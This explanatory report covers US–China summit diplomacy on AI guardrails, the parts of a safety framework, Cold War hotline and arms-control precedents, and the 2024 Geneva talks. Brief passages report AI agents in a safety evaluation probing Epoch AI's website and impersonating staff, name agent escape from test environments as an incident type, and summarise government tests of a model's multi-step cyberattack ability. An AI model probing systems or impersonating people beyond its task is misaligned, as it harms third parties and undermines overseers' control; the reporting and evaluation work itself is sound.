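# US–China summit diplomacy on AI guardrails and what an AI safety framework would need

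## What AI guardrails are and what a safety framework has to do

An AI guardrail is a limit or duty that a government, or a company acting voluntarily, places on how people develop, test, release or use artificial intelligence. An AI safety framework is the larger set of rules, institutions and procedures that one or more states use to limit the risks of the most capable systems. In road safety, a speed limit would be a guardrail, while the framework would also include vehicle inspections, the police and the courts.

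In 2026 the leaders of the United States and China, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, took up AI guardrails. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the third meeting Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that neither side had announced what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply.

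### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program performs well on a vast body of data. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering questions about chemistry. The frontier moves as companies release new models. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer ones, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others, including most of the leading Chinese companies,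 publish the weights, so that anyone can run or alter the model. Nobody can recall the weights of these open-weight models after they are published.

Diplomats discuss three families of risk. The first, misuse, covers people who use a model to do harm, above all by breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons. A model could coach someone with little training through biological laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. Two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have measured models' ability to carry out cyberattacks directly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3 started with a foothold in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and attempted a 32-step attack that would take a human expert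 roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and weakly protected targets. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited its next Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

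Loss of control concerns AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. An agent may pursue its task by means that nobody authorised. In October 2026, during an outside company's safety evaluation, agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. They reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The case was minor compared with the agent incidents of that summer.

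AI can contribute to military escalation even when its users have no malicious intent and the system operates as instructed. Armed forces may use AI to interpret sensor data, recommend targets or direct weapons. If such a system wrongly classifies an exercise as an attack, a commander with minutes to respond may have no time to check the result, and the other side's systems may already be reacting.

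### Why Washington and Beijing matter most

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as Caixin Global (2026) summarised it, counted 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. If a rule bound only one of the two countries, models with the same abilities would be available from the other after some delay, and much of the diplomacy depends on how long that delay is.

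Most measurements put Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one index. Its data run to December 2025 and show that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a lag of six and a half months. CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested as of April.

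CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American model should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

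DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a lag of only two months. Much of the difference came from tests that were not public. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI had never published, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5; on a well-known mathematics contest, the two scored 97% and 100%. Similarly, the Chinese company Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose questions could not have leaked into the training data. Beijing has some reason to distrust these figures, since CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers chip export controls. But CAISI fixed its benchmarks before it saw the DeepSeek results, and it ran the model on the settings DeepSeek recommends.

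Other accounts make the gap look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. The Stanford index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. MeriTalk reported that the index also showed the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025, which Epoch AI's data do not show. These percentages measure the gap in scores rather than in time. When both models answer almost everything correctly, as in the mathematics contest, a lag of many months appears as a difference of only a few points, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

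It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. UK AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Artificial Analysis's index ranked Kimi K3 third in July, but by late November it gave the top American model 65 points and the top Chinese model 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that the firm changed its method in between. The article cites an Epoch AI estimate that the lag is six to seven months, and projects that it could reach nine if tighter limits on chips and on copying from American models take hold.

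The United States has a much larger lead in hardware. 80,000 Hours puts its AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. But Chinese models lag by only six to eight months, so a dangerous ability that appears in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one within a year, quite possibly with its weights published.

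### Four kinds of guardrail

Guardrails differ in how much a state must give up, and communication agreements require the least. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a channel through which either government would tell the other of a serious AI incident. A state that joins such an arrangement keeps all its models and weapons and gives up only some secrecy when a serious incident occurs.

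Transparency requires developers or governments to disclose what they are building and how they control it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Disclosure is riskier between rival countries than within one, because an honest description of a model's dangerous abilities also shows a rival how strong its owner is.

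Limits on use rule out certain applications of a technology without restricting the technology itself. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An army that accepts these limits gives up some speed and has to trust that its opponent has accepted them too.

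Limits on development are the most demanding guardrails, because they slow or cap the building of more capable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for "pacing" the frontier in this way. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much time as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better. On that view, no lead is ever large enough to justify slowing down.

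### The six functions of a framework

A complete AI safety framework has six parts: a defined scope, testing before release, domestic incident reporting, communication between states, verification, and consequences for breach. More demanding guardrails need more of these parts. A cap on development needs all six, while a hotline can do some good with only a few.

The scope settles which models, companies and uses the rules cover. Legislators have often defined it by compute, the processing power used to train a model, measured in operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's act starts at 10²⁶. Such a threshold could fit the Chinese industry badly. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking,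 released that November. The Chinese model took about one eightieth of the compute but scores higher on Epoch AI's capability index, at 145 against 139. Both thresholds would cover Grok 3 but exclude Kimi K2 Thinking, along with most of the Chinese models of 2025 for which Epoch AI has an estimate. A US–China agreement that copied either number would bind mainly American companies. Negotiators could define the scope by measured ability instead, but they would first have to agree on the tests.

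Testing a model before release shows what it can do while there is still time to hold it back. For open-weight models, that time can be very short. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July; UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. Neither body had any power over a Chinese company's timetable. In the DeepSeek case, the developer's figures differed from the outside evaluator's by half a year, so a framework also needs a requirement about who does the testing.

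Domestic incident reporting requires companies to tell their own government about incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's escape from a test environment. Concerns about customers, investors and lawsuits can discourage companies from reporting, so the rules need to define an incident, set a deadline and name an office to receive reports. Communication between states depends on domestic reporting, because a government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. It also requires named officials on both sides who can be reached at any hour, and a prior understanding of how serious an incident must be before one side contacts the other.

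Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. This is difficult with AI because, unlike a missile, a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, hide or alter within hours. Large data centres are far harder to conceal, but their size and number of chips show only what a country could train there.

The last function is to impose consequences for breach. Within a country, these can be fines or an order to withdraw a product. Between two great powers, no court can compel either side, so the usual consequence is that the injured side also stops complying or takes back something the other values, such as access to its market.

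### What a summit can produce

Leaders seldom draft summit agreements themselves. Their officials meet for weeks beforehand, settle what they can and leave the leaders a few open points. When officials haven't prepared a text on a subject, the summit tends to produce only a promise of further talks, which is how KJZZ described most of the results of Trump's November trip.

The most common product is the readout, one government's own summary of a meeting. It puts that government on record but does not commit the other side. When CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, China had issued a readout of the Shenzhen meeting but the White House had not. The Chinese readout did not mention AI chips, one of the most closely watched issues before the meeting. Readouts and officials' remarks also differ on what the leaders agreed. Bessent described an agreement about military decisions. The Chinese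 state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's sentence does not mention the military, and it describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement between the two leaders.

A fact sheet, like a readout, is a unilateral document. It lists what a government believes it has obtained. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), issued after the September visit, begins with "Delivering for Americans", which suggests that it was written for an American audience.

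Both governments agree on every word of a joint statement. Such a statement normally creates a political commitment, so a state that breaks it loses credibility and goodwill, but the other has no legal claim. A legal claim requires an agreement that both states intend to be legally binding, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 they must then carry it out in good faith. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, although presidents conclude many binding executive agreements without a Senate vote. CNA reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, so a treaty on AI would go to a Senate that the president's party does not control.

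A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because they recorded commitments that both had accepted. In 1974 it ruled that France was bound by its public declarations that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, after looking for clear terms and an intention to be bound. When Trump said on 20 November that "we're going to do some joint guardrails", he announced a plan to agree on something later, with no term that either side could break.

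Arrangements can last without legal force. The United States and China struck a tariff truce in October 2025 without a treaty, and they have extended it to 10 January 2027. Each can restore its tariffs if the other does, and each would notice at once because importers pay tariffs openly. If one country broke a promise about what a company trains inside a data centre, the breach would not automatically be visible to the other.

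## Hotlines, arms control and the 2015 cyber accord: what rivals agreed before AI

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to make agreements that no court would enforce, and each could see only part of the other's forces. They began with a telegraph line in 1963 and then agreed on rules for their warships. By the late 1980s, each was letting the other's inspectors into its missile plants. The United States and China later copied the less demanding of these arrangements, with poorer results.

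### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). The United States proposed a direct link that December, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament".

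The Washington–Moscow hotline ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. It carried text, and each side wrote in its own language. The annex, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), even specifies a year's supply of spare parts. Each government had to keep its end working and ensure "prompt delivery" of messages to its leader, but the memorandum did not require the leader to reply.

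The first substantive message came nearly four years later, on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* notes that Moscow began most of the exchanges. On 8 June, after Israeli forces torpedoed the American ship *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft to the scene. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for American entry into the war, so Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, took part in the White House discussions. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he describes this message as a very successful use of the line.

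Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria. Johnson replied calmly and, according to Miller, ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because Israel had already taken the ground it wanted. The line also could not make either government decide faster. On 6 June Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer an American proposal for a ceasefire and withdrawal, and in the meantime his envoy at the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without the withdrawal that Moscow wanted.

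Later leaders used the hotline to apply pressure as well as to reassure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he and an aide sent a message over it during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". Even so, the two governments have kept it running since 1963 and replaced its equipment several times.

### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Washington proposed talks the following year, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

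The agreement set rules for how commanders should behave, but did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. Commanders could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft or drop hazardous objects near them, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Both navies also had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, report incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review them.

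The annual meeting went ahead in 1980 despite a serious dispute. In April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States alleged that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in May, as Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement broken, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish social programme to show their displeasure.

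In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the agreement had "worked very well". He said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at an annual meeting, the Soviet navy stopped it, and that the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Moscow complained. Lehman was judging an arrangement that his own navy ran, and nobody can know how many collisions would have happened without it. But he described concessions by both sides, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow.

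The agreement did not end dangerous flying. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew low past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, the U.S. Naval Institute reported. The two navies still held their annual consultations in 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement*.

### From satellites to inspectors

Limits on missiles are harder to check than rules against buzzing ships, because a captain can see a foreign aircraft overhead but the missiles sit deep inside the other country. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and neither admitted inspectors.

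A similar proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the difference to better satellites. Vaynman and another political scientist later gave more weight to changes in the missiles themselves. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so a photograph of a rocket on a pad did not show what it was for. By 1971 the military missiles stood in hardened silos at isolated bases, while space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch centres. The two explanations are compatible, since a sharper photograph helps only if the objects in it look different. If satellites made the difference, better sensors may solve the problem for AI too, but if the missiles did, negotiators have to find an observable feature that distinguishes military or dangerous AI from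 the rest.

Satellites could not do the same for the medium-range missiles in Europe, which moved on trucks and could travel at night. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused. American officials then realised they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants working on stealth aircraft and radar.

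In the second round the negotiators narrowed what inspectors would check. American inspectors would watch the gates of one Soviet missile plant, at Votkinsk, where workers also assembled a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Inspectors would also visit declared bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. Coe and Vaynman point out that everyone understood the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and by 1991 their forces had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

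The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five-year gap between accusation and withdrawal fits that argument. Inspection had also always depended on political relations. Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of the New START treaty a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

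### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made two arrangements in 1998 similar to the US–Soviet ones. In January their defence ministries signed an agreement on "a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety", and in April the two countries agreed on a presidential hotline. The maritime agreement provided for regular meetings, but unlike the 1972 agreement it had no rules for what a pilot or captain must do in an encounter. The two militaries did not agree on such rules until 2014, and those rules were non-binding.

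On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts and got no answer.

In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own direct line. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

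The equipment worked in both 2001 and 2023, so the explanation must lie with the people and governments using it. Chinese officers have little authority to discuss a crisis with foreigners before the leadership has settled its position. An official who answers too early may contradict the account Beijing gives the next day, so it is safer to wait. This probably explains much of the silence in 2001. In 2023 the refusal was deliberate. Beijing treats military contact as a sign of good relations and withholds it to show anger. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China also cancelled the maritime safety meetings, whereas Moscow and Washington had kept theirs going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

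The United States and China also have different interests in safe encounters. American and Soviet warships followed each other around the world, so both navies gained from rules. Most US–China encounters happen close to China, often because American forces are gathering intelligence there. American officials recall Chinese counterparts comparing safety arrangements to a seat belt that encourages a speeding driver. For Beijing, some risk of an accident may help keep American aircraft away.

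A hotline for AI incidents could fail because officials cannot respond until their leaders have decided on a reply, or because a government withholds contact on purpose. Letting named officials acknowledge a message before that decision would help with the first problem, but a government that has chosen not to respond will not change its mind because the procedure is better.

### The 2015 accord on commercial cyber theft

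In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House fact sheet. They also promised to give timely answers to requests for help with investigations, set up a hotline for disputes about those requests and hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year.

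The clause about intent exempted ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could steal the plans of an American fighter jet for China's air force without breaking the promise, but not steal the same company's plans for an airliner and pass them to a Chinese manufacturer. The victim of an intrusion can often see which files were taken, but finding out who received them, and why, is much harder.

The best-known evidence on compliance is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye counted 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working in China's interest. The number of networks with an active intrusion fell from around 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord.

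The fall in intrusions began before the accord, although the accord may have prolonged it. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also fighting corruption in the army, where some hackers worked for private clients, and he began reorganising the armed forces at the end of 2015. In the weeks before the summit, American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. FireEye thought that several of these pressures had contributed, and that the remaining intrusions had become more focused. Its count is also a weak test of the accord, because it mixes commercial theft with the espionage that the accord permitted and would miss hackers who had learned to avoid detection.

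By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. In November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that Chinese activity had gone well beyond the accord's limits. In December the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries. Beijing denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a tariff war, so China had less to lose from American anger than in 2015. The most plausible reading is that the threat of sanctions led China to make the promise and hold back for a time, and that its restraint weakened as relations worsened.

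### Two theories of why arms control is rare

Rivals seldom agree not to build weapons, even though doing so could often save them money. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, this is because states refuse inspections close enough to detect cheating, which may also reveal how to attack or outbuild them. They consider the familiar explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by allowing inspections.

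Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any period with probability *λ*. The monitor detects an attempt with probability *τ*. Keeping the deal is worth a surplus *S*, and new weapons would bring a gain *G*, measured against what the cheat would get if caught. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the state keeps its word if

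[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the monitor ends the deal if it detects the attempt or the weapons appear. The right side is the expected gain. Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If secret arming has a 5% chance of success in each period, the monitor must detect an attempt about 5% of the time. If that chance rises to 15% and nothing else changes, the monitor must detect an attempt 29% of the time. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

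That gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

In Iraq in the 1990s, verifying disarmament required more inspection than Saddam Hussein could safely allow. The office that had concealed his weapons programmes also guarded his life, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed inspections even after he had given up the weapons, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence that he still had them. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how few supplies it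 had. The great powers did limit battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that spies can watch. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but their evidence does not establish how much of that arming a milder trade-off between transparency and security would have prevented.

Vaynman and her colleague later asked which technologies make this trade-off severe, based on whether an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. The researchers classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

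| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, tanks: agreements checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

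Satellites moved into the worst category for arms control as they became more useful. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When Washington and Moscow discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Those talks failed, and so did two later attempts. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only treaty in this category, has no verification system.

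### How far the theories apply to AI

On the first theory, a state that secretly broke an AI agreement would have large advantages, because models are easy to hide and little can be learned from the outside of a data centre. Monitors would therefore need to get inside, but states may be willing to allow only limited access. Unlike an inspector at a missile plant, who could not carry off a missile, an inspector with full access to a model's weights could take the model. One who could read the training code might also learn how to build the next model. The same building may also hold customers' data and military work.

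The trade-off is milder for some parts of the problem. Anyone can already test China's open-weight models without access to Chinese facilities, as CAISI and UK AISI have done. For unreleased models, the two governments could look for a measurement that, like the INF sensor's, establishes only one fact. Coe and Vaynman add that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state had complied. Washington and Beijing would each have to believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated that party, and the Iraqi inspections give them reason to doubt it.

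Vaynman and her colleague put AI in the worst category and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable obstacles. Military and civilian models may differ only in their software, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. That diagnosis is convincing, but the evidence for their prediction is weaker than it appears, partly because the category contains only five technologies. Their study also left out enabling technologies, such as electricity and communications, which only improve weapons. They describe AI as an enabling technology too, so the record of drones and satellites may not be a good guide to AI.

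Coe and Vaynman's argument also concerns rules that permit civilian uses and forbid military ones. A cap on all very large training runs would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles to prevent the building of tanks. That ban would have been much easier to check, but civilians would have lost the benefits of cars and lorries. A cap on AI training has the same drawback, since companies expect to earn a great deal from the models it would forbid.

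Where limits on what a country possesses are impossible to verify, Vaynman and her colleague suggest limits on behaviour, which a rival can judge by its effects. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked this way. The cyber accord did so less well, because victims could see the theft but not its purpose. For AI, this approach favours banning certain uses, such as attacking hospitals or power grids with agents, over banning the models that could carry them out. The disadvantage is that the other side learns of a breach only after the damage is done.

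Both theories assume that governments would want a deal if they could verify it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness has to come first and that rivals often lack it. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) traces it to domestic politics, arguing that uncertainty over a change of leaders or social unrest can make agreement possible, according to New Books Network's summary. Fear seems to have created the willingness to set up the hotline. Diplomats had raised the idea of a direct line as early as 1958, when the telegraph technology was already old, but it made no progress until the Cuban crisis.

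## 2023–2024: the first US–China talks on AI

Washington and Beijing began to discuss AI without a precipitating event like the Cuban missile crisis. In an October 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison urged them to start early. They drew lessons from the nuclear talks but warned that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons mattered at least as much as the similarities. Private companies were building AI, models were much harder to count than missiles, and the technology was advancing too quickly for negotiations that lasted years. Kissinger and Allison proposed that President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping tell each other in person how they saw the risks, and then appoint American and Chinese scientists to advise them. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could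 follow.

### Bletchley Park and Woodside

Britain invited China to the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the opening day. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley Declaration* (2023) reported that China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union had agreed on a declaration. They acknowledged in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted no limits on building them. On the second day, Britain, the United States and several allies agreed with leading companies on testing models before release, and China took no part.

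Biden and Xi met two weeks later at a country estate in Woodside, California. The South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would pledge not to use AI in controlling nuclear warheads, but they agreed only to hold talks. According to the American readout, the aim was to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese statement was vaguer, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) later reported that Xi had seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. But the two governments had not settled what the talks were for, and this caused trouble six months later.

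### Seven hours in Geneva

The delegations, each with about nine officials, met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to a Chinese readout translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

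Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), led a long presentation on how to evaluate and monitor models. The Americans also complained that China was misusing AI, including in ways that threatened human rights. The Chinese officials protested against American restrictions on chip exports and investment, and argued that the United Nations should take the lead in governing AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) does not mention chips, and the Chinese readout does not mention misuse.

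Participants have since described the day as disappointing. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In the interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (WVIA, 2026), Center said his counterparts were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. These accounts mostly reflect the American view. From Beijing's perspective, a government that was cutting off China's supply of advanced chips was now proposing to discuss limits on what China might do with AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

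The choice of Yang suggested that China wanted something different from the meeting than the United States did. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Bloomberg that Beijing was treating the dialogue as part of managing its relations with Washington, while Washington was treating it as part of managing AI risk. Another analyst, Jennifer Welch, was more hopeful. She took China's attendance as a sign that it had its own worries about AI, because it came even though the United States announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods on the day of the talks. Sheehan's explanation accounts for China's attendance equally well, since a government trying to steady a relationship has a reason to attend talks despite new tariffs.

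American officials said beforehand that they were not seeking any particular deliverable, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), so the lack of an agreement was not in itself a failure. But according to Center, the aim was to frame an agenda for later talks. The two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work, according to the Mint opinion article *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, but they set no date for that work.

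### Why no second round followed

After the meeting, Geopolitechs thought a second round was likely. In late August, Sullivan met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The two agreed to arrange a second round, according to the Chinese press release in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it never took place.

The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, blames the staffing. Its *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that diplomats and White House generalists ran the channel, without institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans did bring technical experts, but that the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls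 lifted. Kelly's presence supports his account of the American side, but the Chinese delegation also included technical ministries. Both sides therefore had some expertise but lacked authority, since Kelly's institute could not order companies to do anything and China had no equivalent institute.

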